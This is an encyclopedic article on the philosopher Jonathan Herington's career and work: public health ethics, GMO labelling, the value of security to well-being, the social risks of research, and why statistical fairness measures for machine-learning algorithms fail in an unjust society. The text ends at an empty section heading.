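# Jonathan Herington: career and work on security, bioethics and fairness in AI

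## Training, academic posts and work in bioethics

Jonathan Herington is a philosopher at the University of Rochester, in New York State, who works mainly on the ethics of risk. He holds a joint appointment in Philosophy and in Health Humanities and Bioethics, a department of the medical school. On PhilPeople, a directory of academic philosophers, he describes his field as the political philosophy of science, health and technology. His examples are dual-use research (research that could help an attacker as well as a doctor), fairness in machine-learning algorithms, the allocation of resources in health emergencies, the harms of climate change, and the labelling of genetically modified food. He also mentions a long-standing interest in security, the subject he first worked on.

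Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health care and the life sciences, such as whether parents may refuse treatment for a child, or who should make decisions for a patient who no longer can. Much of Herington's work is in public health ethics, a branch of bioethics that deals more with whole populations than with single patients. *Ethics and Public Health*, a guide from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, describes public health as whatever a society does to secure the conditions its members need to be healthy, including economic and social conditions. Moral problems usually arise when these collective measures conflict with what an individual wants.

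Health humanities is a looser term. The University of Rochester runs a certificate in it, and the university's *Our News* describes it as using the methods of the humanities to study the physical side of health and medicine, their effects on society and what they mean to people in different cultures. Students learn close reading and visual analysis, and choose courses on the history of medicine, on narrative, and on culture and the body. In the university's *Faculty* directory, Herington's colleagues include a historian of consumer protection, a scholar of medical photography and a lawyer who works on clinical decisions. Herington's own work is closer to bioethics, and his listed interests are research ethics, the ethics of AI and public health ethics.

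Herington holds his joint appointment as an assistant professor, the rank that both departments listed in mid-2026 and his own website still listed in September. On the philosophy side, the University of Rochester's *Jonathan Herington* profile lists one course, "Data, Algorithms, and Justice", whose title matches the research on algorithmic fairness he has published since 2020. The best guide to the medical side is the university's *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor*, a January 2026 job advertisement for new colleagues in that department. The new hire would spend about half their effort on scholarship. The rest includes short elective courses for medical students, two courses in the master's programme and the supervision of master's projects, and the department's staff also do clinical and community service. Herington's own terms may well differ, since he also teaches in Philosophy.

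### Brisbane, Canberra and Birmingham

Herington comes from Brisbane. In *Food Security and GMO Labeling with Dr. Jon Herington* (2019), an interview for Kansas State University's Global Food Systems podcast, he explains how he got into philosophy. He says he was terrible on his high school's debating team because he kept trying to work out the right answer instead of scoring points. At university, somebody suggested that he might like a philosophy course for that reason.

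According to *Jonathan Herington*, the short biography on his website, Herington took a BA with first-class honours in international relations and philosophy and a BSc in microbiology at the University of Queensland. The two fields meet in the study of epidemics, which governments often treat as threats to national security. Herington wrote on this subject early. His chapter *The Concept of Security* (2012), in a book on infectious disease control, appeared while he was finishing, or had just finished, a doctorate on the same concept at the Australian National University in Canberra. The ANU School of Philosophy's *Graduated PhD Students* dates the thesis, "The concept of security: uncertainty, evidence and value", to 2013.

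From Canberra he went to the University of Birmingham, in England, as a research fellow in a unit called Medicine, Ethics, Society and History. In 2014 he and Kelley Lee, a scholar of global health, published a paper on Taiwan's observer status at the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization. The paper still belongs as much to international relations as to ethics, and its title presents the case as one about the limits of health diplomacy.

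At this stage he worked mainly with Angus Dawson and Heather Draper, on obesity. *Obesity, liberty and public health emergencies* (Herington, Dawson and Draper, 2014) starts from the political stalemate over measures against obesity, such as taxes on saturated fat, limits on the size of sodas and rules about food advertising. Many of these seem to work better than simply telling people about the risks. But governments have been slow to adopt the stronger ones, largely because food companies, free-market think tanks and the popular press attack them as interference with choices that affect only the chooser. Some supporters of intervention had therefore proposed calling obesity a public health emergency, since in an emergency the state may override liberties it must otherwise respect.

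The three authors argued that obesity, contrary to first appearances, shares some of the morally important features of a public health emergency, but they did not argue that it is one.

Lawrence Gostin, a prominent American scholar of health law, responded in the same journal with *Public Health Emergencies* (2014). He credits the three with valuable insights but objects to calling a long-standing hazard such as obesity an emergency, for reasons more political than philosophical. The word has legal consequences, he argues, and it would lose its force if officials stopped reserving it for sudden events. Herington, Dawson and Draper published a one-page reply in 2015, titled "What counts? Justifications, not labels".

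Gostin's worry is a good one, but it applies most to the campaigners who wanted to use the word, and Herington and colleagues had stopped short of using it. Their claim leaves open the perhaps more awkward possibility that some of the reasons that justify coercion in an outbreak could apply to obesity, whatever anyone calls it. A list of shared features cannot settle whether those reasons are strong enough to justify a soda limit.

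### Kansas State and the case against GMO labels

In 2014 Herington became an assistant professor of philosophy at Kansas State University, where he stayed until 2019. His chief collaborator there was Scott Tanona, a colleague in the department and a co-host of the podcast, with whom he worked on the risks of scientific research. On food he wrote alone. ProQuest, a database of scholarly publications, dates his "Against the Autonomy Argument for Mandatory GMO Labeling" to April 2018. (GMOs are genetically modified organisms, and here the term means crops whose DNA scientists have altered directly, without conventional breeding.)

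Manufacturers choose to print most of what appears on a soup can. The government polices those statements for misleading claims, which is why orange juice cartons make clear whether the juice comes from concentrate. It requires only a few disclosures, such as nutritional content and allergens. Herington thinks it requires the nutritional ones because they are expected to benefit public health.

Campaigners for GMO labels at first gave the same reason, that GMOs were risky and shoppers should be warned. According to Herington, the evidence did not support them. Researchers tested the compounds in GMO foods as they would those in a new pesticide or a conventionally bred strain of corn, and found little or no additional health risk. Around 2013 or 2014, campaigners changed their argument. They now said it made no difference whether the foods were dangerous. People wanted to know what they were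 eating, as polls confirmed, and a label would respect their autonomy by letting them choose.

For Herington, whether more information can leave people less free depends on what autonomy is, and he sets out two accounts of it in the Global Food Systems podcast. On the libertarian account, people are autonomous as long as others leave them alone and do not force or manipulate them. On the perfectionist account, people must also understand the relevant facts and have reflected on their desires enough for the choice to be really their own. Nobody meets that standard completely, so on this account autonomy comes in degrees.

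He illustrates this with a doughnut shop. A customer who buys a doughnut for the taste of fried dough acts autonomously, even if the purchase is unwise. Another customer wants above all to be healthy and buys the doughnut believing that doughnuts are a superfood. Nobody has coerced this customer, but the perfectionist will not count the choice as autonomous, because it rests on so bad a mistake that it does nothing for the customer's goal. The standard requires people to know what they are doing, but not to choose well.

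Herington thinks that many shoppers are in roughly the same position with GMOs as the second customer is with doughnuts. He cites a Pew poll in which about 40% of people considered GMOs unsafe to eat. For a shopper who believes this, even an accurate label about genetically modified ingredients works as a warning and strengthens the false belief. Herington considers this manipulation, so he thinks the label reduces the autonomy that was supposed to justify it. He argues that a state that cared about autonomy would do better to pay for a long campaign of education and dialogue, though he admits this would be much harder than printing labels.

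*Against the Right to Know*, an undated abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the paper, adds another account of autonomy. It distinguishes neo-liberal, solidarist and perfectionist "regimes" and concludes that none of them supports mandatory GMO labels. It adds that the same accounts do require companies to provide other kinds of information, so the argument does not apply to food labelling in general.

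The argument is persuasive in claiming that true statements can mislead, most easily when the listener already believes something false. Its empirical claim is weaker. Polls showing that many people think GMOs are unsafe don't establish that labels strengthen that belief. Labels might even weaken it. One of the podcast's hosts estimated that 70 to 80% of the food in an American store contains something from a GMO, and shoppers who saw the same notice on most products might well stop worrying about it. Only a study of how shoppers respond to real labels could settle this, and the argument against labels depends on their strengthening the false belief.

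Herington also takes seriously people whose objections are not based on a mistake. Some object to altering organisms in this way on religious or ethical grounds, and the safety evidence does not affect their objection. Others know the evidence well but want more than the roughly twenty years of experience that existed when he spoke. He believes that both groups are smaller than the group who have never looked into the question. They still have a real interest in knowing, so he favours what he calls passive labelling, in which the manufacturer prints a hotline number or a QR code that shoppers can scan. This lets people with settled convictions find out without showing other shoppers anything that looks like a warning.

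Congress had passed a law on the disclosure of bioengineered food in 2016, but the Department of Agriculture had not issued its final rules when Herington gave the interview in late 2018. He expected the rules to permit passive labelling, which made the compromise practical. Passive labelling inconveniences sincere objectors, who must use a phone to check every packet, whereas someone with a nut allergy can read the back.

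### Rochester

Herington left Kansas State in 2019 for the University of Rochester. Its medical school was one of the first to set up a division of medical humanities and bioethics, in 1984, and made the division a department in December 2021. The university describes this as an outgrowth of the school's "biopsychosocial" model, which treats illness as psychological and social as well as biological.

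Before moving to Rochester, Herington wrote about obesity with two other ethicists and about GMOs by himself. His co-authors at Rochester include doctors, and his work there relates more closely to decisions that hospitals and state officials have to make.

"The Ethics of Implementing Emergency Resource Allocation Protocols" (2023) concerns the rules for deciding who gets a ventilator or an intensive-care bed when a hospital has too few. Philosophers tend to debate which principle these rules should follow, such as saving the most lives or giving everyone an equal chance. Judging by its title, the paper addresses the later, more practical problem of putting the rules into use. Herington's six co-authors include Richard Dees, the first author, a philosophy professor with a secondary post in bioethics; Margie Hodges Shaw, who trained in law and philosophy and leads the clinical ethics team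 at Strong Memorial Hospital; and Jessica Shand, a paediatrician whom the University of Rochester lists among its bioethics affiliates. The paper continues Herington's interest in emergencies, but it takes the emergency as given, whereas the obesity paper had examined what makes something an emergency.

He has also worked on at least one project outside philosophy, a 2024 study of ventilation during COVID-19 in a school for students with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The study had eighteen authors, including Martin Zand and John Foxe.

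In 2025, Herington published "Expanding End-of-Life Options for Incarcerated Individuals" with Kwasi Boaitey, who directs behavioural health and social work education at Rochester. American prisoners are getting older, and more of them will spend their last months in custody. Using New York State as a case study, the two argue for expanding medical release, which lets seriously ill prisoners leave before their sentences end. According to the University of Rochester's summary, they also examine barriers to release and recommend policy changes. In recommending what a state should do, they go further than the obesity paper did. There, Herington and his co-authors described the moral features of a problem but declined to say that it met the definition of an emergency.

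The department has since announced that the National Academy of Medicine, which advises the United States on health and medicine, invited Herington and Lainie Ross, the department's chair, to take part in its 2026 Richard and Hinda Rosenthal Emerging Leaders in Health and Medicine Forum in Washington. The invitation-only forum brings academy members together with people in the early and middle parts of their careers. Ross, a member since 2023, was to take part as an academy member, and Herington, whom the department describes as an "Emerging Leader", as one of the early- and mid-career participants. By then Herington was spending much of his time on AI, including a new ethics consultation service for researchers and developers of digital tools at Rochester.

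## Security and risk: the philosophical arguments

Six years after his doctorate, Herington published *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (2019), a detailed argument about why security matters to people. It starts from the ordinary judgment that a tenant whose landlord could evict them in any month seems badly off, even if the eviction never comes. Security is useful to the tenant because it makes them more likely to keep their home. The harder question is whether it is also good for them apart from that. If it is, a risk can make a person's life worse even when the harm never happens.

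Herington uses "security" to cover far more than safety from violence. A person can be secure in any prudential good, meaning anything that makes their own life go better, such as health, income or housing. Their security in a good is roughly the probability that they will enjoy at least a given amount of it, such as clean water every day for twenty years or an income of at least $20,000.

Philosophers usually divide security into an objective and a subjective kind. Herington distinguishes three senses:

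- Fact-relative security is the objective probability, given the state of the world, that a person will enjoy a good.
- Belief-relative security is the probability that the person assigns to enjoying it.
- The affect of security is a felt state of calm assurance, distinct from any belief about being safe.

Belief and feeling usually go together, but not always. Someone with an anxiety disorder may believe they are safe without feeling any calm, and an undocumented migrant on anti-anxiety medication may feel calm while expecting to lose their job and home.

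### Ava, Bao and Carol

Herington adapts his main example from the bioethicist Michael Selgelid. Three women have led equivalent lives up to their thirtieth birthdays, when each has a heart scan. Ava's scan shows a congenital defect with a 30% chance of killing her in any given year, and she learns the result. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results, nobody notices, and she is told that her heart is fine. Carol's heart is fine, and she is told so.

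Ava and Bao each have a 70% chance of surviving each year, so at thirty their chance of reaching forty is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8%. They have the same low fact-relative security of reaching forty but quite different beliefs, since Bao is as confident as Carol. Against the odds, both survive the decade. All three women spend it in outwardly identical ways and die in a car accident at forty.

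Herington accepts that anyone would have good reason beforehand to choose Carol's life over Ava's or Bao's, but he is asking how the three lives compare once they are over. He thinks that only Ava's was worse than Carol's, though many people feel that Bao's was too.

The example works only if chance is a real feature of the world. If the laws of nature settle everything in advance, Bao was always going to reach forty, and in that respect she never differed from Carol. Herington recognises this and treats the future as open. He also leaves other people out of the example, because someone who plays with explosives in the basement may wrong the people next door without harming them, and our disapproval could easily distort our judgment of how well those neighbours' lives went.

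Herington takes the main theories of well-being one at a time and asks which sense of security could be good in itself under each. Hedonism is the easiest case. It holds that only the quality of a person's experience matters, so Ava, who is frightened, is worse off than Bao, who is not. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Jeremy Bentham called this fear the "pain of anticipation" and thought it could be as bad as the loss itself. People who live with lasting risks to their basic needs don't find it exhilarating, unlike people who pay to be frightened by horror films and roller coasters, where the fear is short and the danger small or simulated.

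Herington argues that calm is good even when the facts don't justify it, because it feels good at the time, whatever it leads to later. He accepts that a false sense of security can get someone killed, but says that people are protected by an accurate belief about the danger, and that fear often makes them think less clearly, so it would be best to know the risk and stay calm.

### Desire and robustness

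Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein uses this idea to argue that risk is itself a harm. People want a lower chance of injury, so raising that chance frustrates a desire, even if they never find out and no injury follows. Behaviour seems to support her, since few people regret paying for insurance they never had to use.

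Herington answers with a dilemma about which desires count. If they are the desires people actually have, then a man who reaches for a glass of awful sherry, thinking it is a delicious chardonnay, benefits from drinking it. People would also benefit when a desire is satisfied without their ever knowing. Herington imagines wanting an attractive stranger on the subway to find him attractive. The stranger does, but neither shows it, and they get off at different stops. He finds it implausible that this made his life any better. A desire theorist can avoid the problem by requiring the person to believe that the desire has come true, but then the belief in one's safety accounts for the benefit, and Bao has that belief.

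The alternative is to count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This resolves the sherry case. But a fully informed Bao would know that her heart was never going to fail before the accident, so she would have little reason to want the defect gone.

This second half of the dilemma may be too neat. Knowing every outcome removes risk, so nobody with that knowledge could care about risk for its own sake. Finkelstein could ask for an adviser who knows all the chances but not the outcomes, and Herington would then need a separate reason to insist on knowing the outcomes. Herington admits that the subway example has limits too. Anyone who thinks a secret betrayal makes a person's life worse already believes that unknown facts can matter, and may say the same about unknown risks.

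Another argument for the value of fact-relative security appeals to goods such as friendship. Philip Pettit argues that friends must be disposed to care for each other in circumstances that never arise. Someone who would drop you if you lost your money is not your friend now, even if you stay rich. Herington distinguishes this kind of robustness from security. Robustness concerns what would happen if the world were different today, whereas security concerns what is likely to happen from now on. The attention of a billionaire's hangers-on may be very secure but not at all robust. The argument also covers only a few goods and certain kinds of change, so it could not show that security is valuable in general.

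### Planning, and Daemen's revision

The philosopher Stephen John offers a different argument, based on our capacity to plan. People are worse off if they cannot make reasonable plans. A plan is reasonable, in John's sense, only if its assumptions are likely to be true, and every plan assumes that the planner will be alive to carry it out. Bao's heart defect therefore deprives her of the ability to make reasonable plans, whatever she believes about it.

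Herington replies by adding a fourth woman, Dina, who has a healthy heart and plenty of evidence that it is healthy, but believes she has Ava's defect. She and Ava both make only short, sketchy plans and achieve very little. On John's view, Dina is better off than Ava because the facts would have supported longer, more detailed plans if she had made them. Herington doesn't think this benefits her. Bao, meanwhile, can plan as freely as Carol.

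Herington agrees that plans built on true assumptions succeed more often, but this makes truth valuable only as a means to success. He considers three reasons for valuing planning in itself. It gives people knowledge of themselves, turns what they get into an achievement, and ties their earlier and later selves together. For example, planning and building a business worth a million dollars is an achievement, while inheriting the same amount is not. All three reasons apply as long as the planner holds the assumptions, even if they are not well founded.

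Achievement is the most doubtful of these, but Herington's answer seems right. If Bao spent the decade building a business, she finished it only because she survived on a one-in-35 chance, and success that depends so much on luck might count for less. But the luck was in staying alive. She did the work herself, and Carol's identical business would have taken no more skill.

In *Being Sure and Living Well*, the political theorist Josette Daemen (2022) agrees that Herington has refuted John but rejects Herington's own claim that rational planning needs belief-relative security. People often make conditional plans, such as starting a family if they find a caring partner. They can do this without believing they will find one, as long as they don't believe they won't. Similarly, Ava can plan for the future if she isn't convinced that she will die first.

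This argument works against anyone who thinks planners must be sure of the future, but it is weaker against Herington, who treats belief-relative security as a matter of degree. Ava gives herself a 70% chance of surviving one year, 49% for two and 2.8% for ten. She can sensibly plan next summer's holiday. She could also make a ten-year plan conditional on survival without contradicting herself, but she would be unwise to give up much for it. Long plans seem to need some belief-relative security, though neither philosopher says how much.

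Daemen argues instead that such beliefs benefit people by sparing them precautions. Someone who feels sure of their safety need not take taxis or stay at home, as a person who fears an attack in the street may do. But they get the full benefit only if the belief is true. A person who skips insurance because they wrongly expect perfect health may face costs later.

For this reason, among others, Daemen redefines security as "sureness", which means that a person is bound to enjoy a good, believes this, and is not afraid. A worker whose contract is about to be extended, but who doesn't know this and worries, lacks full job security. Daemen (2024) adds in *Just to be sure?* that the belief and the lack of fear must rest on an awareness of the relevant facts, as when a renter knows that her landlord plans to keep letting to her.

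Daemen also objects to defining security as a probability, on the grounds that a probability is a scale, like height, and a scale has no effects. This objection matters little, because a 30% chance of death is as definite a condition as a height of six feet, and Daemen uses the same probabilities to measure how far someone has security. The requirement that all three parts be present together matters more. On that definition only Carol is fully secure, which may explain why so many people prefer her life to Bao's. Daemen denies that being bound to enjoy a good tomorrow makes anyone better off today, but suggests that a true belief may be worth more in itself than a false one. Bao was wrong about her heart for ten years. If knowledge is good for people, as some theories Herington considers hold, her mistake made her life slightly worse than Carol's, and the risk need not have harmed her.

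### Health security for populations

Governments often appeal to "health security" when they spend money to prevent catastrophic threats to public health. In *Health Security and Risk Aversion*, Herington (2016) interprets this appeal as an aversion to risky policies. He explores three reasons avoiding risk might be a worthwhile aim in its own right: security may be intrinsically valuable, societies may need it to plan, and caution may be the right response when officials have very little information. Whichever reason applies, a government must decide how much expected health to give up for greater security, which he regards as a value judgment that nobody had properly recognised.

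Suppose that one policy will certainly save 1,000 life-years, while another has an even chance of saving 2,000 or none. Both save 1,000 on average, so an official who looks only at averages has no reason to prefer either. The variance (the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean) is zero for the first policy and a million for the second, so an official who dislikes variance will choose the first.

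The 2019 definition of security is the probability of getting at least a given amount. If the country needs at least 900 life-years, the sure policy is certain to deliver them and the gamble has only a 50% chance. If it needs 1,500, the sure policy is certain to fail and the gamble still has a 50% chance, so the gamble is more secure despite its higher variance. Which policy is more secure can therefore depend on the threshold, which is easy to miss when people discuss security in general.

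A policy with an even chance of saving 1,000 or 2,000 life-years has higher variance than one that is certain to save 1,000, even though it can never do worse. So variance is at best a way of choosing between policies with similar averages. Herington uses it roughly this way in *Risky Research and The Value of Security*, a talk at Monash University in Australia, where he points out that two experiments can have the same expected value but offer different degrees of security. His examples of risky research include field trials of geoengineering and gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population).

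At a Cambridge seminar in July 2017, Herington (2017) defined an individual's health security as low variance. He was defending spending on emergencies such as Ebola against critics who say the same money would save more lives if spent on malaria, AIDS or maternal mortality. He argued that an emergency sharply raises everyone's chance of dying or becoming permanently disabled in the near future. This, he said, undermines the stable expectations people need for complex life plans, a harm that totals of expected health leave out.

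The argument is better than the definition, which measures security by variance. If the only question is whether Ava will be alive at forty, her 2.8% chance has the same variance as a 97.2% chance, so the definition makes her as secure as someone who will almost certainly live. The probability of staying alive and able-bodied for at least ten years would avoid this result and still capture what Herington says emergencies threaten.

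The first of the 2016 reasons is also hard to reconcile with Herington's 2019 conclusion. If the claim is that health security is intrinsically valuable because each person benefits from a lower objective risk, the 2019 paper contradicts that claim, since it denies that fact-relative security is good in itself for anyone. The two could be reconciled if the value belongs to a population rather than to its individual members, or if it guides choices before anyone knows the outcome. The 2019 paper leaves room for political duties to protect people from grave risks, so Herington can consistently tell a ministry to avoid gambles. But he can no longer say that a gamble directly harmed the people exposed to it if it turned out well and the public never heard about it.

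The planning argument still holds if it is changed to say that people need to believe they are safe in order to plan. On this version, a hidden epidemic threat does not interfere with people's plans until it strikes, while a false alarm does so immediately. Health officials then have a reason to consider what the public believes as well as the actual danger, but they also have an awkward incentive to reassure people. Honesty needs a separate justification, such as the precautions people would take if they knew about the threat. The argument from limited information avoids this problem because it concerns how officials should decide and makes no claim about how a risk affects the people who bear it.

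### The social risks of science

A laboratory that makes a virus more transmissible also risks the health of people who never agreed to take part. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), a paper commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health, reviews the debate over such work. In 2012 researchers published experiments that had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

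In *The Social Risks of Science*, Herington and Tanona (2020) treat this as one case of a wider problem. They define "social risks" as those that research imposes on people other than its participants and scientists. These include dangers to bystanders, laboratory accidents and the misuse of published results. They also include what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of harm when scientists accept a false conclusion or reject a true one, for example by declaring a toxic chemical safe.

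*Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* noted in 2008 that US federal regulations mentioned only a duty to minimise risks to research subjects, although a study inside a home, say, may also endanger other people who live there. The usual remedy is to apply the two tests that protect participants to non-participants as well, requiring that they give informed consent and that the benefits outweigh the risks. Herington and Tanona argue that both tests are hard to meet when a risk is widely spread and the people affected can reasonably disagree about it.

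Consent is difficult to apply to research that could cause a pandemic. A volunteer in a drug trial can avoid the risk by refusing to take part, but people who might be exposed to a pandemic cannot. Requiring all of them to agree would let a single objector stop research that millions wanted, but without that requirement, consent would no longer protect those who object.

Weighing risks against benefits avoids the veto but requires a common scale, and people disagree about the scale as well as the facts. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* reports interviews about studies in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, who might pass the infection on. One African scientist thought this risk mostly academic in places where the disease was already common. A researcher from a high-income country worried more about unlikely but severe outcomes. Both could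 accept the same probabilities and still disagree, like two officials with different attitudes to the 2,000-life-year gamble.

Herington and Tanona propose treating social risks as political rather than moral problems and drawing on political philosophy to address them. States already impose risks on people who object, for example by setting speed limits or siting power stations, and they justify this partly by how they reach the decision. On this approach, someone with the authority to decide must use a procedure that people who disagree with the outcome still have reason to accept. A scientist or an ethics committee need not find the one correct balance of risk and benefit. Selgelid proposes a related principle, that policy on such research should reflect citizens' values and attitudes to risk as far as possible.

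This seems a better description of the problem than the consent model, though the problem is just as large. A majority can vote to put a minority at risk, so the procedure would need limits. An escaped virus can also cross borders, and no electorate includes everyone it could reach. Selgelid asks for consultation with other countries, but that gives them much less say than a vote would.

The bioethicist David Resnik responded in the same journal with a two-page letter, *Public Engagement and the Social Risks of Science* (2021). Herington and Tanona do not appear to have published a reply.

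## Why statistical fairness measures fail in an unjust society

Herington published his first paper on AI while he was still at Kansas State, with Bruce Glymour, a philosopher there who works on causation. ProQuest dates the paper to 29 January 2019. Herington lists the subject among the problems to which he applies political philosophy, but he does not seem to have explained in print how he came to it.

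The order of his publications suggests that Herington came to algorithmic fairness fairly directly from his earlier work, though this is an inference. By 2019 he had spent years studying risks that institutions impose on people or fail to protect them from. A bank or court that scores people with an algorithm also decides who will bear the risks created by its uncertainty. He also had a suitable colleague in Glymour, who had already written with Scott Tanona, Herington's collaborator on "The Social Risks of Science". That paper appeared only in late 2020, after both of Herington's early papers on fairness, so its publication cannot explain the move.

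In *Measuring the Biases That Matter*, Glymour and Herington (2019) used causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to show why some measures of bias must trade off against each other. American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, such as rejecting people because of their race, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule hurts one group more than another. Researchers who compared an algorithm's error rates across groups usually said they were worried about disparate impact. Glymour and Herington argued that these comparisons actually measure disparate treatment, and do so in a complicated and unreliable way. To measure error itself, they recommended accuracy measures such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome.

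A year later, Herington no longer focused on accuracy. In his solo paper *Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World* (2020), written for a New York conference on AI, ethics and society, he argues that the three most popular families of fairness measures depend on assumptions that fail in an unjust society. Better prediction does not solve this problem, because an algorithm can predict the effects of injustice very accurately.

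### Three measures and why they conflict

The measures use three variables. R is the algorithm's classification, such as "high risk". A is a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, across which researchers test the algorithm's fairness. Y is the target property the algorithm tries to predict, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same value of".

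- Unconditional independence, R ⊥ A: the algorithm flags the same share of each group.
- Target-conditional independence, R ⊥ A | Y: among people who have the target property, the algorithm flags the same share of each group, and it also does so among people who lack it.
- Classification-conditional independence, Y ⊥ A | R: the same share of flagged people in each group has the target property, and so does the same share of unflagged people.

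Herington uses skin cancer to show what is wrong with unconditional independence as a fairness measure. If women's lesions were malignant more often than men's, a perfectly accurate algorithm would violate the measure because it would correctly rate women as higher risk.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in one group and 40 of the 100 in another have the target property. These shares are the groups' base rates. A perfect classifier flags exactly those 60 people. It fails unconditional independence, since it flags 20% of one group and 40% of the other, but it passes both conditional tests, because in each group it flags everyone with the property and nobody else. To pass the unconditional test by flagging 30 people in each group, it would have to flag at least ten people in the first group who lack the property and miss at least ten in the second who have it, which would mean at least ten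 missed cancers if the property were a malignant lesion.

Real classifiers make mistakes. Suppose another one finds 80% of the people with the property in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the property who get a flag | 16 of 20 | 32 of 40 |
| People without it who get a flag | 8 of 80 | 6 of 60 |
| All people who get a flag | 24 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
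| Flagged people who have the property | 16 of 24 (67%) | 32 of 38 (84%) |

This classifier satisfies target-conditional independence but fails the other two tests, and no adjustment will make it pass all three. Computer scientists had shown before Herington wrote that such measures cannot, in general, all be satisfied at once.

If a group has base rate p, and a classifier flags a share t of its members with the property and a share f of those without it, the classifier flags p × t + (1 − p) × f of the group. When two groups have the same t and f but different p, these totals are equal only if t equals f, which makes the classifier no better than chance. Unconditional and classification-conditional independence also cannot both hold when base rates differ. If the classifier flags the same share of each group, and both a flag and its absence are equally informative in each, the base rates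 must be equal. When base rates differ, only a classifier that is perfect or wrong about everybody can satisfy both conditional measures.

The gap between 67% and 84% in the table comes entirely from the base rates, since the classifier finds and misses people at the same rates in both groups. In an apparently earlier abstract of his paper, on the conference programme page *Sat 8, Spotlight II (w/coffee)* (AIES, 2020), Herington uses this kind of fact to make the bold claim that the conditional measures really measure the injustice of the society in which someone uses the algorithm. The published abstract leaves this out, probably wisely, because a gap can also reveal a defect in the algorithm. For example, an algorithm trained mostly on photographs of men's skin might miss more cancers in women.

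### What the measures take for granted

None of the three measures shows why a group difference exists, so anyone who uses one as a test of fairness has to make assumptions about causes, which Herington calls idealisations. Unconditional independence is a sensible test if the groups would not differ in the target property without some injustice, or if the difference should not affect the decision. Target-conditional independence relies on the target property being a fair benchmark, so that a group difference in classifications is acceptable as long as it comes entirely from a difference in the target. Classification-conditional independence requires only that a classification mean the same for everyone who receives it, regardless of how they received it.

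Herington thinks these idealisations fail in three circumstances, one of which is historical injustice. For example, a bank might want to predict which borrowers will default. Members of one group default more often because discrimination kept their parents from buying homes, leaving them without family savings. A perfect classifier would satisfy both conditional measures, but the bank would still turn the group away more often because of the past discrimination.

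The injustice may also be ongoing. Suppose an employer predicts which applicants will still be in the job after two years, and supervisors push women out. Women then have a lower retention rate, and an accurate classifier will rate them lower. Nothing in R, A or Y describes what the supervisors do. Unlike the bank, which cannot undo what happened to its customers' parents, this employer could stop the injustice, but it might conclude from a good score on a fairness test that there was nothing to stop.

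Finally, it can be legitimate to let a sensitive attribute affect a decision to repair an injustice. Herington gives affirmative action as the classic example. His subtler example is an algorithm that predicts which elderly people will need health support services. It would be unsurprising if its scores were associated with race, even if nobody intended this. Herington judges such an association by which group it favours and how it affects overall equality, whereas unconditional independence treats an association in either direction as a failure.

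Defenders of the statistical measures could reply that Herington conflates whether a procedure discriminates with whether society distributes its goods justly. The bank's classifier may be fair as a procedure even though the result is unjust, and equal predictive accuracy might be the right test of the procedure. This reply is reasonable, and it leaves the measures with a real but narrower use. However, a bank that relied on it could no longer cite its test results as evidence that its lending was fair overall.

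### Distributive fairness

The perfect classifier from the earlier illustration also shows why Herington looks beyond the classifications. Suppose the group with 40 flagged people is the disadvantaged one. If flagged people get help through a social worker, that group gains, because 40 of its members get help and only 20 people in the other group do. If flagged people are refused a loan, the disadvantaged group loses. R, A and Y have the same values in both cases, so none of the three measures can distinguish them.

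Herington instead proposes measures of what he calls distributive fairness, which judge an algorithm by how its use distributes benefits and burdens. Applying them requires knowing how the decisions affect people, which is often harder to find out than how many people the algorithm flagged. For example, refusing a loan might even benefit an applicant who would have defaulted and lost a house.

Past data may not settle such questions, because nobody has observed what would have happened under the algorithm's recommendations. An abstract in a version of the conference programme hosted by EasyChair (2020) addresses this problem. The researchers studied judges' bail decisions and developed a way to test how far a predicted effect depends on the assumption that no important factor is missing from the data. Researchers can use the test to see this uncertainty, but not to remove it.

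Herington also notes that political philosophers have long disagreed about what to equalise. Some want to reduce inequality in income, wealth, resources or well-being. Others doubt that anyone can equalise well-being and would equalise opportunities or luck, and still others care most about people's status and power as citizens. Herington thinks researchers on fair machine learning have made too little use of this debate. The choice of what to equalise can change whether an algorithm is judged fair. For example, a welfare office might use an algorithm to send more money to poor families while subjecting them to humiliating checks, which would narrow the gap in income but widen the gap in status.

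Strict equality faces what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. Suppose a test detects 90% of malignant lesions in men and 70% in women. A designer could equalise the rates by making the test worse for men, but some men would die as a result and nobody would be better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) finds this pattern in many current fairness measures and proposes "levelling up" instead, by setting minimum standards of performance for every group.

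Herington gives priority to the worst off and accepts inequalities so long as we have done as well as we can for them. In the cancer example, the designer should look for ways to raise women's 70% detection rate and leave the men's rate alone if lowering it would not help women. A minimum standard of 80% would be less demanding, since the designer's duty would end once women's rate reached it.

He calls this a prioritarian principle, but it is more demanding than prioritarianism usually is. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but a large enough loss to others can still outweigh those benefits. Taken literally, doing as well as we can for the least well-off would mean accepting a fall in men's detection from 90% to 71% to raise women's from 70% to 71%, which few doctors would agree to. Another abstract that AIES lists in the same session as Herington's proposes a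 compromise for allocating resources, which favours the less advantaged unless this sacrifices too much efficiency, though someone still has to decide how much is too much.

Herington makes an exception for goods such as access to voting, where he thinks we should demand strict equality, but he leaves open which other goods qualify. One plausible reason for the exception is that when some people gain voting influence, others lose it. If a city uses an algorithm to place polling stations and one district gets much shorter queues, the extra votes cast there reduce everyone else's influence. A better cancer test for men doesn't make women worse off in that way. If this is the reason, the exception would also cover other goods that some people can gain only when others lose out, perhaps including places at selective universities.

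### Other critics of fairness measures

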